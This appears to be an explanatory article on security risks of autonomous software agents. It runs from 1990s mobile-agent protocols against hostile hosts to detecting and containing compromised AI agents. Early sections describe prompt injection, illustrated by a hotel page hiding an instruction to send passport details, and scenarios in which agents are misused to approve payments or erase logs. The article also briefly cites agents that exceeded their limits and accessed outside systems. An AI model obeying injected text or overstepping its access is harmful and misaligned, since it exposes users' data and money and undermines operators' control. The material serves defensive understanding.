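# Security risks of autonomous software agents that deal with other systems without user oversight

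## What autonomous software agents are and what it takes to stop a compromised one

A software agent is a program that works on a task for its owner and chooses its own steps. Programmers have built such agents since the early 1990s, at first as programs that moved between computers and more recently as AI systems that use websites, accounts and payment services. An agent's main attraction is that it works while its owner does something else, but this also means the owner may learn very late that somebody has tampered with the agent or deceived it, or that it has gone beyond its task.

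The usual example is an agent that buys an air ticket. *Security for Mobile Agents* (Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, 1996) describes this with four computers, one each for a customer, a travel agency and two competing airlines. The agency writes the agent and the customer sends it out. The agent queries the flight database on the first airline's server and stores the results, then moves to the second airline's server and does the same. It compares the fares, goes to the airline with the better flight, reserves the seats and returns to the customer. Each computer on which the agent runs is a host, and the customer's machine, which sends the agent out and receives it back, is the home host. The customer here is also the operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and is answerable for it. When a traveller uses a company's booking service, the traveller still owns the agent,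 but the company is its operator.

This agent reserves seats but does not pay for them. Paying would require a credential (a password, key or token that lets its bearer act on a system), and any host that runs the agent can read what it carries. Farmer and colleagues therefore expected the customer to make the purchase separately. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) proposed a similar split in *Mobile Agent Security*, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withdrew in 2018 because technology had changed. A "window shopping" agent would travel and look at prices, while a second agent stayed on a trusted machine and signed for the sale.

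AI agents have since taken over the payment step too. In Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI Turns Searches to Sales*, the writer had the AI agent in the Comet web browser book a Southwest flight. OAG's *June 2026* (2026), a review of airline technology, reports that the travel platform Mindtrip has worked with Sabre and PayPal so that an agent can book and pay for a real ticket. Agents now often hold the authority that designers in the 1990s wanted to keep at home.

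### Code that travels and requests that travel

A mobile agent, like the one in the 1996 errand, is a software agent that moves with its code and data from one computer to another and continues running there. How much of the agent moves depends on the system. Jansen and Karygiannis contrast a Java applet, which brings only its code into a web browser, with Aglets, a system from IBM Japan whose agents also carried the values of their variables. A mobile agent can keep working after the machine that sent it goes offline, which made the design attractive for the phones and pocket organisers of the time.

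An AI agent is a software agent that is driven by a large language model and can use tools, accounts and networks. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies describes the model as one part of the agent, alongside external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. The agent's program usually stays on one machine. The model interprets the goal and picks a tool, the program sends a request, the reply comes back as new text for the model, and the cycle repeats. Only the requests, the messages and the credentials that authorise them cross the network.

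"Returning to the host" therefore means something different for each kind of agent. A mobile agent's code and stored data come back to the home host, where the owner can examine both. An AI agent's code never left, so it returns only a report, such as a message that the flight is booked, with a reference number. The owner can check the number with the airline, but the rest of the report comes from the same program whose conduct may be in doubt.

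This difference also affects control. The owner of a mobile agent running on an airline's server cannot watch or stop it without the cooperation of whoever runs the server, who may be the attacker. The operator of an AI agent can do more, because the agent sends its requests from a machine that the operator controls or rents. The operator can record those requests and kill the process, but cannot see what the receiving system does with a request or take back a credential that someone there has copied.

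### Compromise, detection and containment

An agent is compromised when it, its data or its access serves purposes that its owner did not authorise. An attacker can cause this, for example, through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction for visiting agents to send their user's passport details to a certain address. An agent's own conduct can also compromise it, without an attacker.

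*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, reserves "security incident" for harm by an outside attacker. It excludes recent cases in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. This distinction is sensible for reporting, since a report on an attack needs information about the attacker. It matters less to someone trying to limit the damage, because copied data are just as hard to recover either way. The wider definition, which covers both kinds of case, is more useful for questions of timing.

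Detection is the moment when a responsible person or system recognises the compromise, and it can come well after the first alert. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes an adverse event, which monitoring may pick up, from an incident, which analysts declare once the evidence meets set criteria. Large organisations log so many events that software has to filter them before anyone reviews them. NIST also warns that the signs of an attack may be more obvious in its later stages, when its impact may be much larger.

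Containment means stopping a compromise from having further effects. Halting the agent may not be enough, because an outsider who has copied its access token can keep using the token until it expires or somebody revokes it.

### Why autonomy delays detection

The most obvious difficulty is that no person sees the intermediate steps. A human travel clerk would probably find it odd if a web page asked for a customer's passport details, but an agent's operator may see only the initial request and the final report. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident with a conventional AI system may involve a single input and output, whereas an incident with an agent unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. Each of these can look harmless on its own.

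How much a person sees of an agent's work depends on how autonomous the agent is. Autonomy ranges from agents that need a person's approval before their code goes live to agents that run continuously with no human involvement. More autonomy makes an agent faster but makes it harder for people to intervene. Agents can also start sub-agents and pass tasks to other agents, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation.

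A second obstacle is that a compromised agent has valid credentials, so defenses that look for unauthorized access are of little use against it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical case of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that is induced to use it by someone who lacks it. The logs record every action under a trusted identity, so they look normal and the attack is detected late.

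In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both and does so, and investigators lose evidence as well as time. Even intact logs can mislead investigators if they do not show whether an agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity, so Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of the identity behind each tool call.

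An agent may also deal with other agents in exchanges that neither owner has on record. Suppose the ticket agent bargains with an airline's agent. The traveller's side may log what it sent and the airline's side what it received, but neither log shows how the other agent arrived at its answer. A message that passes through a third party's tool may not appear in either log. Jansen and Karygiannis described an early form of this problem in 1999, in which a mobile agent left parts of its audit trail on several platforms that might record the same event differently. They added that if nobody detected tampering immediately, it might be impossible to trace the culprit after the agent had moved on.

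Regulation fills only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, with logs kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and that a gradual compromise may go unnoticed for longer than six months. According to a 2025 essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, safety work typically dealt with individual models or agents, and no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents behaved with one another's.

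### A timing model

The cost of late detection is easier to see as a sum. The formula is only an illustration, and the numbers that go with it are invented:

**exposure time = time to notice + time to recognise + time to stop**

Exposure time runs from the start of a compromise to its containment. Suppose a booking company's agent reads a page with a hidden instruction at 9:00. By 9:10 it has sent a file of passenger details to an outsider, and at 10:40 it buys a non-refundable ticket for a stranger. An alert about unusual traffic appears at 11:00, and at 11:40 an analyst concludes that the agent is compromised. At 12:00 the company halts the agent and cancels its credentials, which stops it from sending a second file at 14:00.

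Exposure time is 120 + 40 + 20 = 180 minutes. A response can prevent only effects that are not yet complete when the agent stops, so the company has saved only the second file. The first file and the ticket are both irreversible effects, meaning that stopping the agent cannot undo them. An airline might agree to refund the ticket, but no outsider can be relied on to give back a copy of the file.

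Only an earlier alert could have prevented the ticket purchase. Even if the analyst and the engineers had responded instantly, they would have stopped the agent at 11:00, twenty minutes too late. To save the first file, the company would have had to notice, recognise and stop the compromise within ten minutes. In practice, that probably requires an automatic halt, which would also cause false alarms. Otherwise, the company needed a barrier that kept the file from leaving.

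The security writer Winn Schwartau measured security in time with the formula P > D + R, meaning that protection must hold for longer than detection and reaction take together. In his example, a jewellery shop has negligible protection and the police take two minutes to arrive. Detection and reaction add up to 121 seconds, which is how long the robbers have to work. A Times Higher Education article on the approach uses the term "exposure time" for the period in which an intruder is free to cause damage.

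An attacker who controls a compromised agent with valid credentials has few protections left to bypass, so stopping the agent depends almost entirely on detection and reaction. Detection can be split into noticing that something has happened and recognising what it is, because a common failure is that an alert arrives and nobody understands it.

The sum is hard to work out during an incident because responders seldom know when the exposure began or whether it has ended. If the stolen file also held a partner airline's password, and the airline didn't change it until 15:00, the exposure lasted six hours, including three after the agent was turned off.

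### What a late response can still do

A response is still useful even if it comes too late to save the first file. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends isolating the agent immediately by revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queued tasks and taking a snapshot of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Responders should also keep the logs, the conversation history and the contents of the agent's memory. They should not simply wipe the machine, because it may hold the only remaining copy of the text that misled the agent.

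Some organisations deliberately leave an attacker active for a while to gather evidence. NIST warns that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may use it to reach other systems.

Warning others can limit harm that the operator can no longer prevent. The passengers in the example cannot get their details back, but they can watch for fraud, and the partner airline can change its password. Finding the cause protects other agents that may be reading the same page. NIST advises responders to search systems beyond the known target, because a superficial search can leave the incident running elsewhere unnoticed.

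Four questions make it possible to compare one case with another:

- Who could see the compromise while it was under way?
- When did someone notice it, and when did someone recognise what it was?
- What did the response stop?
- What was already beyond recall?

The answer to the first question is often awkward, because the party that can best see what the agent is doing may be an airline or a website that does not know whose agent it is and has no duty to tell the owner. The last question can go unanswered for months, since an operator may know that a file was sent outside the organization without knowing who has read it.

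## A purchasing agent on a hostile host

A mobile agent that goes shopping has to run on the shops' computers. Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, illustrates the risk with a 25-line procedure for an agent that buys flowers. The agent gets a list of flower shops from a directory service and visits each one to ask the price, storing the lowest price so far and the name of the shop. After the last shop, it orders from the cheapest one, pays from a wallet of electronic money and returns home with the wallet.

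To run the purchasing agent, a shop's computer must read the agent's code and change its stored values, so the shop has full access to everything the agent carries. Most computer security never had to deal with this situation because whoever maintains a computer normally also uses the programs on it.

The simplest attack is theft. If anyone who knows the string of bits that makes up an electronic coin can spend it, the host can copy the string and spend the coin. The original stays in the agent's wallet unchanged, so the theft may not be noticed until several stops later, when the agent tries to pay with a coin the host has already spent.

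A host can also rig the comparison. Suppose the first shop asks €24, the second would normally ask €20 and the third would ask €18. The second shop reads the stored €24 and quotes €23.50, which is still the lowest price so far. It then makes the agent act as if it had reached the end of its list, so the agent buys there without visiting the third shop. The owner pays €5.50 more than the third shop's price and gets a result that looks correct. As Hohl points out, the host can do this without altering the code, so the attack leaves no trace there. It only has to treat two of the program's "if" conditions as always true, the test for a lower price and the test for the end of the list.

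The host can instead refuse to run the agent, delay it or delete it. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of a host that delays a stock market order. A host can also run the agent several times, or answer its requests with a false time or random number.

A programmer might add a fraud check to the agent, but the host runs that check too. Oey, Warnier and Brazier, in *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, note that a malicious host can change the agent's flow of control to skip the check. Only the shop can see the attack during the visit, because the owner is offline or waiting. The owner finds out when a payment fails, after the thief has already spent the coin.

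### Four directions of attack

Hostile hosts are one of four classes of threat that Jansen and Karygiannis distinguish in their NIST guide:

- **Agent against host.** A visiting agent uses up the shop's computing power or reads files that it has no permission to read.
- **Host against agent.** The shop copies the agent's money, changes its data or refuses to run it.
- **Agent against agent.** An agent poses as a well-known seller and persuades another agent to hand over a credit card number or digital cash.
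- **Outsiders against the agent system.** Someone intercepts an agent's order on the network and sends it again several times, so that the agent buys more than its owner wanted. This class also covers attacks from remote hosts and agents, and ordinary break-ins to the host's operating system.

Hosts have good defenses against visiting agents. They can run an agent in a sandbox, check who signed it and limit what it may use. In their 2003 survey, *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle considered protecting hosts from agents more or less easy, but thought protecting an agent from its host was very difficult and perhaps impossible.

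Even an agent that carries no money can reveal information about its owner. In one of Jansen and Karygiannis's examples, a host detects that someone's agent is communicating with a travel agent. Even if the host's administrators can't read the messages, they can guess that the owner will soon be away from home. They could sell that guess to a suitcase manufacturer or pass it to burglars.

### What an owner can and cannot secure

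In 1996, Farmer and colleagues sorted possible protections by difficulty, assuming that many hosts would belong to competitors. Some were already easy to provide. An agent's author can sign its code so that any later change can be detected, and hosts can encrypt an agent while it travels between them. A host can also decide what a visiting agent may do based on the agent's author, owner and current state.

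Other protections seemed impossible. An owner cannot make a host run an agent correctly, run it to the end or send it on to the right place. The owner normally cannot check the answer either, because an owner who already knew it would not have needed to send the agent. Test agents whose answers the owner already knows help only a little, since a careful dishonest host would interfere only in rare but important cases.

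An owner also cannot keep an agent's working data secret from its host, which is why the airline agent reserved seats without paying for them. If an agent carries a usable key or credit card number on an untrusted machine, someone will read it. But the agent can encrypt data it won't need again before it returns home, so that only its owner can read them.

A middle group of protections was possible but needed new research. One was a test, supplied with the agent, that lets each new host check whether the agent has arrived in a harmful state. The test mainly protects the host, but it can also reveal that an earlier host tampered with the agent.

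Farmer and colleagues also drew practical rules from their airline example. The first airline could change the number of seats in the agent's order from two to 100. The agent would then fill up the second airline's cheap flight, and later customers would have to fly with the first. To prevent this, the agent's owner should cryptographically seal any data that stays fixed while the agent travels, such as the number of seats. The agent should also make its important decisions on a neutral host. The flower agent, for example, would collect the prices and compare them at home. This protects the comparison but gives up some of the convenience of sending an agent.

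### Trusted hosts and trusted hardware

An owner could send agents only to trusted hosts. One commercial system, Jumping Beans, had every agent return to a secure central host before each new stop. But Hohl observes that trust depends on the task. An airline may be a reliable company, for example, but a customer would not want to depend on its goodwill when comparing fares. A list of trusted hosts may also leave out the shop with the lowest price.

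Trusted hardware is meant to protect the agent without relying on the shop's goodwill. The shop installs a sealed processor or smart card that its staff cannot open or control, and the owner encrypts the sensitive part of the agent and sends it to that device. This assumes that the seal holds, that the manufacturer is honest and that shops will pay for the device. In 1999 Hohl found no commercial application that created demand for such devices, and so no manufacturer that made them. Claessens and colleagues add that even smart cards do not always withstand advanced attacks.

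Suitable hardware appeared later. Oey and colleagues describe two uses for the Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations. The chip can compute a fingerprint of the computer's hardware and software, which shows whether anyone has modified them. It can also carry out a critical operation on encrypted input and return a result that only the agent's owner can decrypt.

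A matching fingerprint shows only that the host is running the expected software, so the owner still has to trust whoever wrote it. Requiring the chip also excludes every shop that lacks one, so Oey and colleagues turn to software methods for open networks. A shop with the chip can still quote more than its best price or refuse to run the agent.

### Computing with encrypted functions

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin looked for a way to run a program on a host without revealing what the program computes. Jansen and Karygiannis explain the idea with two people, Alex and Barb. Alex has a secret function *f*, and Barb has an input *x*. Alex encrypts the function and sends Barb a program that computes the encrypted function. Barb runs the program on *x* and returns the encrypted result, which Alex decrypts to get *f(x)*.

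For example, suppose Alex's function is *f(x) = 3x + 5*. Alex encrypts the 3 and the 5 with a method that lets others add encrypted numbers, and multiply them by unencrypted ones, without decrypting anything. If Barb's input is 4, Barb multiplies the encrypted 3 by 4 and adds the encrypted 5. The result is an encrypted 17, and Barb learns neither of Alex's numbers.

In 1999 the method worked only for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, and nobody had built a version whose speed Hohl could judge. The flower agent's main step, comparing two prices, does not fit easily into that form. Craig Gentry's fully homomorphic encryption of 2009 removed this restriction in principle, since it allows any computation on encrypted data, though it takes a lot of computing time.

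The shop has to learn whether the agent wants to buy, which creates a harder problem. Algesheimer and colleagues, whose work Claessens and colleagues summarise, pointed out that a host that can read the program's output can run it again with different inputs. A flower shop could try €20, €21, €22 and so on until it found the highest price the agent would accept. To prevent this, Algesheimer and colleagues proposed an independent online service that performs part of the computation without learning what it is about. This works only if the service does not collude with the shop, and the agent has to contact the service during its trip.

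Encrypted functions could also let an agent sign an order without revealing its owner's private key. Hiding the key is not enough, because a shop that can feed any text into the signing function doesn't need the key. Sander and Tschudin therefore proposed "undetachable" signatures, which tie the signing function to the owner's conditions. Kotzanikolaou and colleagues built a version on RSA, a widely used signature method with a public modulus *n* and a private key *d*:

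1. Before the agent leaves, the customer turns their identity and conditions, such as "a dozen roses for at most €25", into a number *h*. The customer computes *k = hᵈ* mod *n*, and the agent carries *h* and *k* but not *d*.
2. The shop turns its own identity, the customer's identity and its bid into a number *x*. It then computes the message *m = hˣ* mod *n* and the signature *s = kˣ* mod *n*.
3. Since *(hᵈ)ˣ = (hˣ)ᵈ*, the number *s* is the customer's valid signature on *m*.

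The shop can produce many signatures this way, but each one is bound to the customer's conditions, so a stolen agent can't sign for a €500 bouquet. The shop can still read the €25 limit and bid exactly that, so the method caps the customer's loss but doesn't ensure a fair price.

### Code that expires

Hohl's own method of prevention, time-limited blackbox protection, assumes that a host will eventually understand the agent and tries to make sure this happens too late. The owner scrambles the code so that it does the same work but is hard to analyse, and gives the agent an expiry date. After that date the agent and its sensitive data are no longer valid. The method works if

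**time needed to analyse the agent > time for which its data stay valid**

This resembles Schwartau's rule for measuring security in time, except that nobody has to detect the attack if the data expire first. Suppose the flower agent and its coins are valid for 30 minutes. An attacker who needs 40 minutes to find the coins gets nothing, but one who needs 20 has ten minutes left to spend them. The attacking host can send the agent on as usual and keep working on a copy.

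The owner would have to know in advance how long it takes to analyse the scrambled agent. Hohl acknowledged that nobody knew whether any scrambling was hard enough or whether anyone could calculate a safe expiry date. The scrambled agent would also be considerably larger. Jansen and Karygiannis found the published examples of scrambling rather trivial and knew of no way to establish the minimum effort an attacker would need. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible for some functions. Their proof does not rule out delaying an attacker, and Claessens and colleagues thought that scrambling could still do this for a limited time in practice.

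The method also requires secrets that lose their value quickly. A credit card number or a home address is still useful to a thief after the agent expires. Romão and colleagues proposed a partial solution for signing keys, giving the agent a new key with a short-lived certificate that states what the key may sign. Because the host controls the clock that the agent reads, someone else has to enforce the expiry, such as a bank that refuses an old coin.

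### From prevention to detection

By 1999 Hohl had concluded that complete protection by software was far from ready for use. Hohl turned to a more modest method, which compares the agent's state after a visit with the state that an honest host would have produced from the same input. Hohl (2000) continued this work in *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States*. Jansen and Karygiannis saw a similar tendency across the field, where protection for hosts mostly aimed to prevent attacks, while protection for agents relied on detecting them, in the hope that the risk of discovery would deter hosts from cheating.

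Deterrence works only if the host has something to lose. An established shop might fear a lawsuit or blacklisting, but a fraudster who can reopen under another name has less reason to worry. Detection also doesn't help an agent that its host has deleted, although Oey and colleagues note that a reliable record of the agent's route can show which host deleted it. An agent that survives with signs of tampering can repeat the work on a host that its owner trusts more.

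Comparing an agent's states can reveal that a host changed a price, but not that it copied a coin, because copying leaves the agent unchanged. Designers therefore also tried to give agents less to steal. Claessens and colleagues suggest a wallet that holds little more than the expected price, or a signing key split among several agents on different hosts, so that no single host can use the key. Anhalt and Kirn, in *Towards Payment Systems for Mobile Agents*, propose a payment system based on accounting principles in which the agents hold no secrets.

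If an agent carries a key and a host copies it, the owner depends on noticing the damage elsewhere. According to Hohl, the owner must then recognise the breach, work out which host on the route was responsible, and prove it.

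## What the home host can find out when the agent returns

When a mobile agent comes home, its owner can easily check whether a host has altered the code, because the signature would no longer match. As Jansen and Karygiannis explain in their NIST guide, the signature stays valid for the original code and data at every stop, but it doesn't cover anything the agent picks up later, such as a result from the second host. This matters little if the agent sends each result home before it moves on. But an agent that carries its results from one competitor to the next gives each of them a chance to alter the others' results. In the late 1990s, researchers proposed several ways to detect such changes.

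### Execution traces

Vigna (1998), in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, proposed that every host keep a record of what it ran. The NIST guide describes the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. While the agent runs, the host writes a trace, a list of the program statements in the order in which it ran them. Where a statement depends on something outside the agent, such as a price from the shop's database, the host adds its signature.
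2. At the end of the visit, the host computes a digest of the trace, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the trace. It hands over the digest and keeps the full trace. A trusted third party may store the digests for the whole journey.
3. If a result looks suspicious, the owner asks the hosts for their full traces. A host can't rewrite its trace at this point, because the new version would not match the digest.
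4. The owner runs the agent again with the recorded inputs and looks for the place where the trace departs from what the program should have done.

In Hohl's flower agent example, the second shop raised its price to €23.50 and made the agent buy before it could reach the third shop, which charged €18. When the owner reruns the agent with the same inputs, it moves on to the third shop because that shop is still on its list. The second shop's trace shows a purchase instead, so the owner has evidence that the second shop interfered.

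However, the second run does not reveal the inflated price. The agent asked for a price and received €23.50, and the second run uses that figure as its input, so this part of the run matches the trace. If the shop had only overcharged, the whole trace would have been consistent.

Tracing also takes a lot of storage, because every host has to keep a trace for every visiting agent in case somebody asks for it, and a long task produces a long trace. The NIST guide adds that the method does not cope with agents that run several threads at once, or with systems that rearrange a program while it runs to make it faster. *Interaction tracing for mobile agent security*, a later thesis from the University of Southampton, treats the agent as a black box and records only its inputs and outputs. That should reduce the detail recorded, but the trace still does not show whether an input is false.

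### One key for each stop

Bennet Yee, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a method in 1997 that does not require the hosts to keep traces. The agent adds a message authentication code to each result. This is a kind of checksum that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The agent uses a different key at each stop and destroys that key before moving on.

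Suppose the agent leaves home with the key *k₁*. At the first airline, it uses *k₁* to compute the code for the fare it receives. It then puts *k₁* through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The result is *k₂*, the key for the second airline, and the agent erases *k₁*. When it reaches the fourth airline, it holds only *k₄*. The fourth airline can't work back from *k₄* to *k₂*, so it can't compute a valid code for a changed version of the second airline's fare. The home host kept *k₁*, so it can compute all the keys and check every code.

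Yee called this property forward integrity. If the agent meets a dishonest host, the results it collected before that visit stay safe.

The scheme is vulnerable because the agent can erase only its own copy of a key. The second airline can copy *k₂* during the agent's visit and use it to compute *k₃*, *k₄* and *k₅*. If the agent later returns to that airline, or visits a host working with it, the airline and its partner can replace the fares from the second stop onwards and give them valid codes. According to the NIST guide, nobody could detect this. The codes also don't hide the fares, so each airline can see what its rivals have quoted unless the agent encrypts the results.

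Yee also considered a trusted service that would time-stamp each result so that nobody could later pass off a new result as an old one. But the agent would have to stay at each host until the next time period began. If each period lasted a minute, the agent could visit at most one host a minute, even though it might need only a fraction of a second at each.

### Chained offers

In *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998) had the hosts seal the results. Each host signs its own offer, encrypts it for the owner, and links it to the previous offer and the next host.

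The following formula uses the notation of Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, in *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, simplified so that every host signs with its own permanent key:

**hᵢ = H(Oᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, Sᵢ₊₁)**

**Oᵢ = Sigᵢ(Enc₀(oᵢ, rᵢ), hᵢ)**

The symbols have these meanings:

- *Sᵢ* is the host at stop number *i*, and *Sᵢ₊₁* is the host that the agent visits next. The home host is *S₀*.
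- *oᵢ* is the plain offer from host *Sᵢ*, such as a fare of €240. *Oᵢ* is the sealed version of this offer, and *Oᵢ₋₁* is the sealed offer from the previous stop.
- *rᵢ* is a random number that host *Sᵢ* chooses. It stops other hosts from working out the contents by trying likely fares.
- *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a short number. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same number.
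- *hᵢ* is the link, the number that ties offer *i* to the previous offer and the next host.
- *Enc₀* means encryption with the home host's public key, so only the home host can read the contents.
- *Sigᵢ* means that host *Sᵢ* has signed the contents with its private key.

The home host starts the chain with a dummy offer, *O₀*, whose link contains the name of the first host. When the agent returns, the home host checks each signature and decrypts each offer to get the fare and the random number. It then recomputes every link and compares the results with the links the hosts signed.

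### Five airlines and a dishonest fourth host

Suppose an agent chooses its own route and collects fares from five airlines, which offer €310, €240, €275, €290 and €330, in that order. When the agent arrives at the fourth airline, it carries the sealed offers *O₁*, *O₂* and *O₃*. The fourth airline wants to sell its €290 ticket. It can't read the earlier fares, but it knows which of its rivals are usually cheap.

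First, it could try to change the second airline's fare from €240 to €340. It can encrypt a new fare because the home host's encryption key is public, but it can't sign the result as the second airline. The home host finds an invalid signature on *O₂*. The fifth airline could have found the invalid signature earlier, since anyone can check a signature with the signer's public key.

It could also delete *O₂* and leave the rest alone. The third airline computed its link from *O₂*, so the home host now computes

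*H(O₁, r₃, S₄)*

and gets a different number from the *h₃* that the third airline signed. The first airline's link doesn't fit either, because it contains the name of the second airline and the next offer in the chain comes from the third.

Finally, the fourth airline could delete both *O₂* and *O₃* and attach its own offer directly to *O₁*. Its own link would then be correct, but the first airline's link would still contain the name of the second airline, and the fourth would need the first airline's private key to change it.

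The home host detects all three attempts, but it can't recover the €240 fare, so the owner has to send out another agent or ask the second airline directly. The check also doesn't always identify the culprit. If *O₂* is missing when the agent returns, the fifth airline could have deleted it as easily as the fourth.

### How two hosts can cut out the offers between them

The NIST guide was too optimistic when it stated in 1999 that hosts could not work together to modify entries in such a chain without invalidating it. Zhou and colleagues explain that two dishonest hosts can remove all the offers the agent collected between its visits to them, an attack called truncation. A single host can do the same if the agent visits it twice. *An Improved Forward Integrity Protocol for Mobile Agents* (2003) also describes an attack in which servers conspire to modify the data of others.

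In the example, suppose the first and fourth airlines are working together. The attack takes four steps:

1. The first airline keeps a copy of the agent as it was on arrival, when it carried only *O₀*.
2. When the agent reaches the fourth airline, that airline contacts the first instead of sending the agent on.
3. The first airline seals its €310 offer again, but this time it puts the fourth airline's name in the link as the next host. It can do this because it is signing its own offer with its own key.
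4. The fourth airline throws away *O₂* and *O₃*, attaches its €290 offer to the new *O₁* and sends the agent to the fifth airline.

The home host receives fares of €310, €290 and €330, and all the signatures and links are valid. The owner buys the €290 ticket, paying €50 more than the second airline's fare, and never learns that the agent went there. If the owner had given the agent a fixed list of five airlines, the two missing offers would have been obvious. The attack works best against an agent that chooses its own route, which is the kind of agent the chain was meant to protect.

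Cheng and Wei proposed in 2002 that each host must have the previous host countersign its offer. To replace its offer, the first airline would then need a second countersignature from the home host, which has no reason to give one. But this defence can fail if an agent visits one host, then another, and then the first again, because the first host is on both sides of the middle host's offer and can forge the key that the middle host uses for countersigning.

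Zhou and colleagues closed the gap by having each host put a copy of that key inside the part of its offer that only the owner can read. If someone replaces the key on the outside, the two copies won't match when the agent returns. The protocol protects against two colluding hosts but not three, although they say it can be extended. It also makes the agent less independent, because the home host must be reachable while the agent is at its first stop, and each later host must stay in contact until the next one has its countersignature. Every host also reveals its identity to the next two.

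Al-Jaljouli (2004), in *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents*, tried to stop hosts from going back to an earlier copy of the agent by having the agent ask each host to erase from memory everything it had learned from the visit. A dishonest host has no reason to comply, and Al-Jaljouli accepts that it may not and suggests using execution traces to find out. A more robust part of the proposal is a second agent that stays at home with the information needed for the final check, such as the name of the first host and a number that identifies the journey, so no host on the route can alter that information.

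That number helps against another attack in Al-Jaljouli's catalogue, in which an attacker replaces the collected data with data from a similar agent. An agent that requested the same fares last week would have returned with a complete and valid chain, which someone could substitute for this week's. Zhou and colleagues give each journey its own sequence number for the same purpose.

*Security in the Sanctuary System* (Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee, 2002), from Yee's own group, states that authenticated connections alone let an owner rely on the route only up to the first malicious server and after the last one. If the servers also keep values that change in only one direction, the owner gets one more guarantee, that the agent passed through the honest servers between two colluding ones only once.

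### What a check on return cannot do

The home host can check a chain of offers automatically every time an agent returns, but the owner has to suspect something before asking for execution traces. In the flower example, €23.50 is a believable price, so an owner who had never heard of the €18 shop would have no reason to investigate.

The owner cannot detect some attacks even with a full investigation. A false fare looks the same as a true one in traces and chains, because the signature shows only who supplied the fare. A host can also copy a password or an electronic coin without altering the agent.

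The home host also can't detect tampering until the agent returns, however good its check is. Suppose the agent visits five airlines for ten minutes each, and the fourth changes its data in the 35th minute. The home host can't notice before the 50th minute. If the owner has let the agent book at its fifth stop, it has already made the booking by then. The delay could be far longer if the owner asks for the traces only after a complaint or a strange bill, and an agent that never returns can't be checked at all.

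In *Defend mobile agent against malicious hosts in migration itineraries*, Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2004) also criticize detection on return because it does not give the owner a correct result. The owner learns that the answer is worthless, often after the agent has carried the damaged data through several honest hosts.

### What the owner can do with proof

Proof of tampering can still be useful after the money is gone. A host that has signed its trace or its offer can't plausibly deny it later, so the owner can demand compensation or at least avoid the host next time. Jiang and colleagues describe work by Vijil and Iyer that identifies which host tampered with the data. They also report that Cheng and Wei's protocols can identify which two hosts colluded, so they can be prosecuted.

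Signatures help even against false inputs, which re-running the agent doesn't reveal. *Evaluation of the Recorded State Mechanism for Protecting Agent Integrity* (Abu Bakar and Doherty, 2008) describes a method in which each host must sign the data it supplies. The method can't tell whether a fare is false, but if the owner finds out in some other way, the signature shows which host supplied it. For example, the owner might learn that an airline quoted the agent €290 for a seat while selling the same seat for €240 on its own website.

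A signed offer works as evidence only if it includes its context. The NIST guide recommends that a host include details such as the time and the question it was answering. This also protects the host, because a dishonest agent could otherwise trick it into signing arbitrary text.

Proof can't bring back leaked data, and it is little use against a seller that has disappeared. The NIST guide warns that the rules governing agents may differ between countries, so even an owner with excellent evidence could have trouble finding a court that will act on it. Avoiding the host in future is easier. In Hohlfeld and colleagues' system, outside authorities can issue certificates about a server's security, including the results of audits and break-in tests, and an agent can consult these before deciding where to go. One owner's bad experience could reach other owners this way if an authority they trust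 takes it into account.

### Checking during the journey

Several researchers tried to catch tampering before the agent got home. Hohl modified Vigna's traces so that the next host checks each run immediately, even if nobody suspects tampering. If the second flower shop cuts the agent's list short, the next host finds this by repeating the work. The tampering is therefore discovered one stop later instead of at the end of the journey. However, the check requires the agent to reach another host, and it comes too late if the agent has already bought the flowers.

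Jiang and colleagues had the previous host check the agent instead. In the first version of their method, the previous host keeps its own copy of the agent running while another copy goes to the next host, and checks that copy when it has finished there. If the copy is intact, the previous host ends its own copy. If not, it sends a new one to a different host. A dishonest host can evade the check by waiting until it is over to tamper with the agent.

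The improved version therefore checks the agent one stop later. Suppose the agent goes from host A to host B, then host C. Before C runs the agent, A asks C for a fingerprint of the code and compares it with the fingerprint of its own copy. If B has altered the code, the fingerprints differ, C discards the agent, and A chooses another host to replace B. A similar exchange covers the collected data. The method fails if B and C are working together. It also does not cover the agent's working state, such as its position in the program, which Jiang and colleagues found too difficult to verify because it changes constantly. A host that alters only the position can send the agent down the wrong branch of the program.

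Other proposals add more agents. In one, two agents travel separately and report their movements to each other, and each checks the other's route for inconsistencies. This assumes that few hosts are malicious and that any malicious hosts the two agents meet are unlikely to be working together. If one agent disappears between two hosts, the other can't tell which host destroyed it.

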